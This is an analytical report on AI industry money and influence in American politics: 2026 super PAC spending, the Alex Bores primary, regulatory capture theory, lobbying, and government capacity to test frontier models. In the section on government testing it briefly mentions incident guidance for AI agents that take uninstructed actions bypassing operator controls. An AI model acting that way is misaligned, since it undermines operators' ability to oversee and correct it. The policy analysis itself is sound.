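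Public First's Democratic arm did something similar in North Carolina. It spent over $1.6 million in a week supporting Valerie Foushee, who sits on the House Democrats' AI commission, with advertisements that never mentioned AI. This account comes from an article in The Nation (2026) whose author works with a group that backed Foushee's opponent. Advertisements like these don't tell voters a candidate's position on AI, so voters who rely on them can't reward or punish it.

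### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, helped write the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI developers. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalled that he learned this in November 2025 and that the group pledged at least $10 million against his campaign three weeks later. It also promised to oppose politicians elsewhere who took similar positions. Fortune (2026) reported Bores's warning that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

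Leading the Future eventually spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Public First and its allies spent more than twice as much to support him. In the 23 June primary, Bores won 35% of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39.1%.

If Leading the Future wanted a representative who opposed AI regulation, it did not get one in Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to back Bores.

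Nathan Calvin, of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him close to winning. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

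Bores's loss supports Kovacevich's view, but Calvin's account is also plausible, and one election cannot settle the matter. Nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither side had spent anything. The attacks made him famous and prompted an enormous advertising campaign in his favour.

Published spending totals for the race range from $21.3 million to more than $27 million. Sledge's lower figure covers only the two main networks. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* cites election filings showing $19.26 million spent for Bores and $8.15 million against him, including spending by allied super PACs. The difference between the two totals suggests that the allies spent about $6 million.

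National totals have similar problems. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, while Stan gives $79 million, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Another figure, $110 million, is close to what the groups had raised. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports that by mid-August they had raised $107 million but spent only $55.5 million on federal races. White cautions in *Tech Influence Watch* that donations, PAC funds and spending are the same money at three stages, so adding them together would count it more than once.

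| Published figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million nationally (Gage) | Spending on federal races by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November |
| $79 million nationally (Stan) | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from White's own list of committees |
| $110 million nationally | Probably money raised, whether or not the groups spent it |
| $21.3 million on Bores (Sledge) | Leading the Future and Public First only |
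| About $23 million on Bores (Stan) | $8.1 million against him and about $15 million from Public First |
| $27.4 million on Bores (AInauten) | All the super PACs for and against him |

Gage also divides the national total by side. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stronger rules or less power for the industry spent $44.4 million. The larger share was spent supporting candidates who favoured stronger regulation or opposing their rivals, and anyone who blames AI money for weak regulation has to account for that.

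### Safe seats and lost races

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge reports that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and AI.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. This may have been a sensible way to buy goodwill as well as a retreat, because a candidate who is certain to win will have a vote in Congress and may remember who helped. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts that groups with narrow interests will favour likely winners, and the two economists found this pattern in House elections from the 1980s.

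Among competitive races, the network spent the most in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in the election filings. Leading the Future also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

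Public First reportedly had 10 winners among its 17 candidates. If each race had been a coin toss, it would have had at least 10 winners about 30% of the time. Party seems to explain the results better than money does. Of the nine network candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so picking the Democrat in every race would have predicted eight of the nine results.

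Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups further from the industry that want to make AI money a liability for candidates, targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

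### Whether the threat worked

Leading the Future might have got what it wanted even if it had lost every race, because a group that relies on deterrence only needs legislators to believe that opposing it will be expensive and unpleasant.

Leading the Future took its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections. A person quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* described their message to politicians as "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Fairshake's targets included Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and it took credit when he lost his seat.

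Seven months later, 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Fear may have influenced some of them. But Fairshake had also spent about $10 million each to help elect two of the 18, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, and that support explains their votes at least as well as fear does. Others may have liked the bill or wanted to please voters who own cryptocurrency. The vote is therefore as consistent with the other three mechanisms as it is with deterrence.

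In 2026 Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. The network's spokesman pointed to victories in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

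The best evidence that AI money deters candidates comes from campaign advisers. *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*, in the Financial Times, reports that party consultants told Democratic candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend, which people close to four campaigns confirmed. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" on campaigns. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Jacquez as saying that many candidates facing the prospect of $20 million against them would find it "easier to say nothing".

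This secondhand evidence supports the claim that some candidates kept quiet about AI, but it doesn't show that any legislator withdrew a bill or changed a vote. A public admission would be better evidence, but a legislator who admitted giving in to pressure would look weak to voters and become a tempting target for other super PACs, so the lack of admissions is little evidence that none gave in.

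The $300 million also seems to have frightened people more than the actual spending justified. By Gage's figure, the industry side spent less than a tenth of that on federal races, though some of the rest may have gone to state races or nonprofits. A group can therefore gain influence just by announcing a large sum.

Some politicians were not deterred, including Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature. He kept campaigning for AI regulation after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill, and he won a seat in the state senate. After the Bores race, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim (2026) predicts in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that members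 of Congress will fear the industry's PACs less and that a strong AI bill could pass early in 2027.

That prediction is reasonable, but legislators could draw a more discouraging lesson from the Bores race. He came close partly because his allies spent $19 million supporting him. A state legislator in a less famous race can't count on that kind of help, and an $8 million attack is miserable to go through even for one who survives it. If legislators' only protection against one group of AI donors is another group of AI donors, they still depend on the industry, though they can choose which part.

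The votes in 2027 will provide a better test. Researchers could compare legislators who face a tough primary soon with those who don't, and check whether the first group backs away from bills they once supported. If both groups behave alike, the deterrence theory will look much weaker.

### Disclosure, public money and limits

Reformers usually propose three remedies, which differ greatly in how easily they can be defended under the American constitution. Disclosure is the easiest to defend. The Supreme Court struck down limits on independent corporate spending in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in the same case. A super PAC must already name its donors, but the named donor may be a nonprofit that doesn't have to reveal its own donors, or a company with unknown owners. Delaware does not publish the owners of companies formed there,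 so a donation through one can appear in the public record under a name voters don't recognize.

Federal law prohibits giving money in another person's name. But the Federal Election Commission needs four votes from its six members to open an investigation, and no party may hold more than three of the seats. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that watchdogs raised concerns in July about "dark money" in AI campaigns. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Leading the Future, a rival of Anthropic, accuses the company and its allies of using five "dark-money" super PACs to support Bores.

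Better disclosure would probably help voters a little. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group and told some of them who had paid for it. Those who were told were more sympathetic to the candidate under attack. A label naming AI investors might therefore have weakened an advertisement about immigration or Trump. But disclosure does little to stop donors from deterring legislators, because a threat works only if the target knows who is making it. Leading the Future, for example, announced its campaign against Bores to the press.

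Public matching funds make candidates less dependent on large donors. New York City matches each dollar a resident gives, up to a limit, with $8 of public money, so a $50 donation becomes $450. Elisabeth Genn, Michael Malbin and colleagues (2012) compared the city's elections under an earlier six-to-one match with state elections that had no match. Almost 90% of the city's census block groups (small neighbourhoods) had at least one small donor to a city council candidate, compared with about 30% for State Assembly candidates. The researchers' organisations favour public funding, and the offices differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

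A candidate for Congress with 10,000 donors giving $50 each would raise $500,000 without matching funds and $4.5 million with an eight-to-one match. That is less than Leading the Future's $8.1 million, but it would pay for a serious reply without help from Anthropic's allies. The government may not raise the payment when an outside group attacks the candidate. Arizona tried that, and the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011).

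The evidence for contribution limits is better than the American studies of donations might suggest. In Colombia, the legal limit on donations to candidates for mayor changes abruptly at certain population sizes, so Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz (2022) could compare similar towns with different limits. The winner's donors received more public contracts, and more valuable ones, where the limits were looser. The study shows that limits can reduce favours to donors, although an American senator has much less control over contracts than a Colombian mayor does.

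American law allows limits on gifts to candidates ($3,500 per person for each election in 2026) but not on independent spending. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), reasoning that large gifts can corrupt a candidate, whereas independent spending is a form of speech. It has since narrowed "corruption" to mean an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one, so a legislator's gratitude or fear does not count. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010), a federal appeals court concluded that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to groups that only spend independently. That ruling led to super PACs.

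Some reformers think the appeals court got this wrong, because a donor could bribe a politician by giving to a super PAC that supports them. Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on such gifts in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025. If courts allowed a limit like Maine's nationwide, it would change AI politics more than any other remedy discussed here. Andreessen's gift to Leading the Future was 5,000 times Maine's limit, and Amodei's gift to Public First was 200 times the limit.

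In *NRSC v. FEC*, which the Supreme Court heard in December 2025, Republican committees challenged a different limit, the cap on how much a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Without the cap, wealthy donors can route more money to a candidate through the party, which may accept much larger gifts than the candidate can. Outside groups might also lose some influence to parties, which have to consider more issues than AI. But the case did not involve independent spending, so Leading the Future and Public First could operate as they did in 2026 with or without the cap.

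## How industry and philanthropic funders shape what officials know

Even a legislator who has a safe seat and doesn't need donors has to learn about AI from someone. Most of the people who could explain it work for a frontier developer, used to work for one, or are paid by a foundation with firm views about AI risk. Relying on them isn't corrupt in itself, but scholars have argued for half a century about when it becomes regulatory capture.

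### Why an industry might want rules

Oil import quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, yet the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that refiners preferred quotas because every new refinery would have claimed a share of a cash subsidy.

An industry can ask the state for money, barriers against new competitors, rules that handicap substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek barriers against new competitors. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that large developers will ask for licences that start-ups cannot afford.

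Stigler also tested his ideas on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these factors explained about half the variation between states. But an honest regulator would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so part of the result reflects sensible policy.

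Small companies can also benefit from regulation. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. The FRONTIER Act, whose duties would vary with a developer's size, fits that pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in ProMarket, a website about economics and politics, criticizes him for overclaiming that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

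### The price of an official's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) treats the legislature and the regulator it relies on as separate actors. In the model, the regulator sometimes finds evidence about a company that the legislature lacks. The regulator can hide this evidence but can't fabricate it, and the company may reward the regulator for hiding it.

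A simplified version of their condition takes a few steps. Let R be what the company gains if the official conceals the evidence, which is also the most it would pay. Favours are expensive to deliver, because a bribe risks prison and a legal favour has to look innocent. Let λ (lambda) be this extra cost, so that the company spends 1 + λ dollars for every dollar of benefit that reaches the official. The official can then receive at most R/(1 + λ), and a self-interested official will be honest only if

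value of honesty ≥ R / (1 + λ)

Suppose λ is 4 and the developer would gain $50 million if Marian Holt, the hypothetical official with the power to block its model, buried her test results. The company could spend up to $50 million to give her something worth $10 million, so honesty must be worth at least $10 million to her for her to refuse. Its value includes her career, her reputation and, in real life, her conscience. If exposure would cost her $3 million and has a 50% chance of happening, her expected loss from it is only $1.5 million, and no civil service pay scale could make up the remaining $8.5 million.

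Changing the other terms is cheaper. If other evaluators will test the model anyway, the company gains less from Holt's silence. Cutting that gain, R, to $10 million lowers the threshold to $2 million. Gift rules and audits that raised λ from 4 to 24 would have the same effect.

Congress could also reduce Holt's discretion. A law might automatically delay any model that breaks into a simulated network in more than 5% of attempts. The developer's model did so in 3 of 40 attempts, or 7.5%, so Holt would have no decision to sell, as long as someone else also received the results directly. But the law would delay the model even if those 3 successes were only a quirk of the test.

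Laffont and Tirole likewise concluded that the way to guard against capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake. For regulated monopolies, they expected this to mean "low-powered" contracts, which let a company keep less of any cost saving. The company then gains less from hiding information about its costs, but also has less reason to cut them.

Laffont and Tirole's model gives more power to groups that benefit from ignorance than to groups that benefit from disclosure. A rival developer that wants a delay cannot pay Holt to reveal a danger her tests did not find. An earlier version of their paper, *The politics of government decision-making*, contrasts this with the theory that regulation goes to whichever group will pay most for it.

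The model is less helpful when the official never learns the truth, since a company doesn't have to reward silence about something only it knows. The model also often overstates the cost of favours. A company that hires an official gets useful work in return for the salary, so λ may be close to zero. Nobody has to mention the job while the official is deciding.

### What counts as proof

A rule that pleases an industry may still be a good rule. Carpenter and Moss (2013) thought that most people who alleged regulatory capture had not tried to prove it, and they proposed a stricter definition. Under this definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

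An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy departed from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended and caused this. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. That works for a drug regulator with a detailed mandate, but the United States has no general statute on frontier AI to measure officials against, and lobbying may be one reason why.

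Capture also comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter conclude that it is neither absolute nor one-dimensional. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 million to the public, and lobbyists weaken it until it is worth $60 million. Repealing it would lose the public that $60 million. But if lobbyists turned the rule into a barrier against start-ups, and the rule then cost the public $20 million, repealing it would be right.

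### Studies of influence on AI policy

Researchers have found a great deal of industry influence on AI policy, but they haven't proved capture by this standard. Most of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all. Stigler's concern that companies would use regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. An economist at a think tank said that such barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

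The interviews also help explain agenda-setting, the channel of influence that the experts named most often. Companies publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for legislation. They also prefer to argue about technical details, where they hold most of the data. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews therefore give one side's impressions, and they predate most current AI laws.

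Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in the news. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, and the team listed 27 patterns, from lobbying and private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers. Two researchers each coded the same 100 news articles independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They counted 249 instances of these patterns. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

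The researchers drew 25 articles from a private forum where they and other researchers shared news, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no pattern of capture | 0 | 11 |

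Lobbying came up very often in the forum articles but rarely in the Reuters ones. Neither sample measures how common it is, because people share articles that interest them and journalists rarely witness private meetings. The patterns were also hard to recognise. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles, and they had none in common for 35.

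Birhane and colleagues count lobbying as a mechanism of capture even if it changed no rule, and a complaint about red tape as a narrative that excuses capture even if the complaint was justified. They call the study descriptive, and in the University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they say that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The 249 instances are best read as a list of methods worth investigating.

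One suspected method is to overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the industry can interpret. Anyone can send a written comment when an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from 10 agencies, and used language models to extract and help classify the sources the comments cited.

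Companies cited less evidence than most other organisations. A company's comment of typical length had about 4 citations, compared with more than 9 in a similar comment from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 made over half of all self-citations. Only 10 of the 38 were companies, and 13 were civil society organisations.

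Companies evidently don't add large numbers of studies to the public record, though they may not need to. In research reviewed by Tran and colleagues, Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so a company's thinly sourced comment may count for more than a professor's careful one. The 2026 study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and it did not cover private meetings. It may also have missed some cases of companies citing themselves, because companies cite web pages most, and these often don't list an author's employer.

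### Lobbying in 2026

Much of the contact between companies and officials happens through lobbyists. Issue One, a political reform group, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). That is about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet accounted for 111 and Meta for 86. Fortune (2026) reported 307 lobbyists for the same six companies in the first quarter.

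In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These totals overstate spending on AI policy, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on subjects such as child safety. Anthropic lobbied mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

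Bloomberg Government tried to isolate AI lobbying and found, in *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, still the most of any large technology company, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

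Industry's share of lobbyists and meetings is more telling than its spending. Spending shows how hard a company is trying, and a company that is losing an argument may spend more than one that is winning. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Europe, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. Officials who mostly meet companies will know their objections to a rule in detail but may have to guess at what other groups object to.

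### Borrowed experts

Many lobbyists used to work for the people they now lobby. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that Tony Samp, founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, went on to head AI policy at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Former Senator Richard Burr, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, also works there. In France, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it, then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

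Companies could be hiring former government staff for what they know or for whom they know. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by following American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by about 24%. The lobbyist knew just as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

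The prospect of a job can also affect decisions while an official is still in government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. Researchers can detect this bias because examiners decide thousands of similar cases. The same bias would be almost impossible to detect in an official like Holt, who might decide a dozen cases a year, all different.

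Governments also gain from hiring people who have worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute. If these institutes were barred from hiring such people, they would be protected from industry's way of thinking but would lose much of their ability to question it.

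Some companies pay for staff inside government. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting an American Association for the Advancement of Science scheme that placed six AI fellows in congressional offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. These staff may have learned industry's assumptions along with the engineering, or some of the extreme proposals may have been unworkable.

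Executives can also advise officials directly. Issue One noted that the White House appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to its advisory council on AI. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described private dinners, briefings and panels where companies explain the technology to officials and, in doing so, suggest which of its risks deserve attention.

Philanthropies concerned about catastrophic AI risk use similar methods. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's funders included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology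 in 2019, and more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a think tank whose staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that year.

Research on capture also depends on donors. Wei and colleagues did their study at RAND with gifts from its supporters. The funders of Birhane's laboratory, which is highly critical of the industry, include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative. Without donors, academics usually have to get money from the government or AI companies.

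### The case against safety advocates

Some critics argue that safety advocates serve the largest developers, whether they mean to or not. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post, in a remark aimed at Anthropic, that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, arguing that big companies don't need to capture AI regulations because they created them.

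The economics behind this charge is sound. A $10 million safety audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer earning $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Even good rules can have this effect. The economist Sam Peltzman's example, reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is American drug trials, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators in a hurry to protect the public from a new technology may expose it to capture. The paper considers AI especially vulnerable because it changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators.

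Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are conflicts of interest in the ordinary sense, even if everyone involved would hold the same views without them.

Another charge is that the advocates themselves capture officials, even without a profit motive. One foundation might pay for a congressional fellow, the think tank report the fellow reads and the evaluator who testifies about it. Three people who seem to have reached the same view independently would then share a funder, and if that funder is wrong about which risks matter, all three may make the same mistake.

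Advocates reply that industry has far more money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, since groups that wanted stronger rules outspent their opponents in the 2026 federal races, but it is much closer to the truth for lobbying.

Their better reply is that they often support rules that big developers oppose. Safety groups sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made frontier developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A front for the incumbents would probably not have sponsored such a bill, although Anthropic came to view it favorably after the legislature amended it.

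Horizon has said that its funders do not choose or place its fellows. But people who apply for this kind of fellowship probably worry more about AI risk than the average policy graduate does, so a donor can change the mix of opinions in Congress without instructing anyone.

Whether a safety rule favours incumbents depends on its details, especially whether it exempts small developers. To prove capture by the advocates, as by industry, critics would have to show that the advocates moved policy away from the public interest, and placing a dozen fellows doesn't show that.

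### Telling persuasion from capture

Officials who refused to meet lobbyists would know less. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials. The staffer said these hires gave Congress useful information about preventing cybercrime, mixed with points that suited the company.

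How much Holt learns from a company's claim depends on whether the company would have said the same thing if the opposite were true. Suppose she thinks her 3 break-ins in 40 attempts are equally likely to reflect a real hazard or a quirk of the test. The company says they reflect a quirk, but it would say so in either case, so she should still put the chance of a hazard at 50%.

Now suppose the company shows her an experiment that would favour it 90% of the time if the break-ins were a quirk, but only 10% of the time if the hazard were real. If the result is favourable, she should lower her estimate of the probability that the hazard is real from 50% to 10%, even though the evidence came from a lobbyist with an obvious motive.

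But the company may have run ten independent versions of the experiment and shown her only the best. Even if the hazard is real, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten would look favourable (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Her estimate should then fall only to about 39%. The presentation would look the same whether the company ran one experiment or ten, so Holt has to ask how many it ran, and she needs the legal power to check the answer.

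Holt may be captured rather than persuaded if she would have judged the same evidence differently from another source. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's experiment on donors and congressional meetings suggests a way to test this. Researchers could send officials the same technical memo under the name of a frontier developer, a start-up or a safety group, and compare their reactions. An agency could also hide the developer's name from some of the staff who assess a model's test results, and check whether they reach the same conclusions as colleagues who know it.

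## Government expertise, budgets and speed

To check a company's experiments on a frontier model, a regulator needs a copy of the model, computers to run it on, staff who can design a good test, the legal power to demand answers, and enough time. Even an honest regulator who lacks any of these has to take the developer's word for part of the assessment.

### What it takes to test a model

Access before release matters most when the release is irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and a tester who finds a danger a week later can only warn people. Developers can withdraw closed models, which run on their own servers, but the public versions are hard to test because they usually refuse dangerous requests. A tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have planned the attack.

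Government testers therefore need a version without the safeguards. In July 2026 American and British testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with closed American models. They ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI. They could do this only because the developers cooperated.

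The precision of a test depends on computing power. Marian Holt has results from only 40 attempts, 3 of them break-ins, so the true break-in rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 20% (a 95% confidence interval). Under a law that delayed any model with a rate above 5%, she could not tell whether this one should be delayed. With 30 break-ins in 400 attempts, the range would narrow to about 5.1% to 10.5%, which is entirely above the limit. If each attempt cost $500 in computing, the extra 360 would cost $180,000, or 1.8% of a $10 million annual budget, for one test of one model.

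A shortage of skilled staff is more dangerous than a shortage of computers because it can produce falsely reassuring test results. A model that breaks into networks when an expert gives it the right tools may fail every time when a novice sets up the test. The novice would then report no break-ins in 400 attempts, which looks like strong evidence of safety.

Legal power matters when a developer does not want to share information with the government. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass the operator's controls. (The NSA and CISA are the government's signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies.) The ninth practice is to notify the government, but all ten are voluntary, so the guidance carries no penalty for a developer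 that does not.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American centre finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Holt has ten days. She could start earlier only if the developer gave her the finished model earlier.

Even a government that has all five may keep them in different offices. No AI statute lets American officials block a model, but in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes that decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The department's own testing centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its findings apparently had little influence on the people with the power to act.

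### The American centre and its directors

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release, and it ran joint tests with its British counterpart that year. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes this as a shift from safety to innovation, but people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it kept testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

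On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre took its latest name from this change, and within two weeks had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Two directors left in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow reports that the administration pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic.

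Burns would have had a real conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models, but he could have stepped aside from those decisions.

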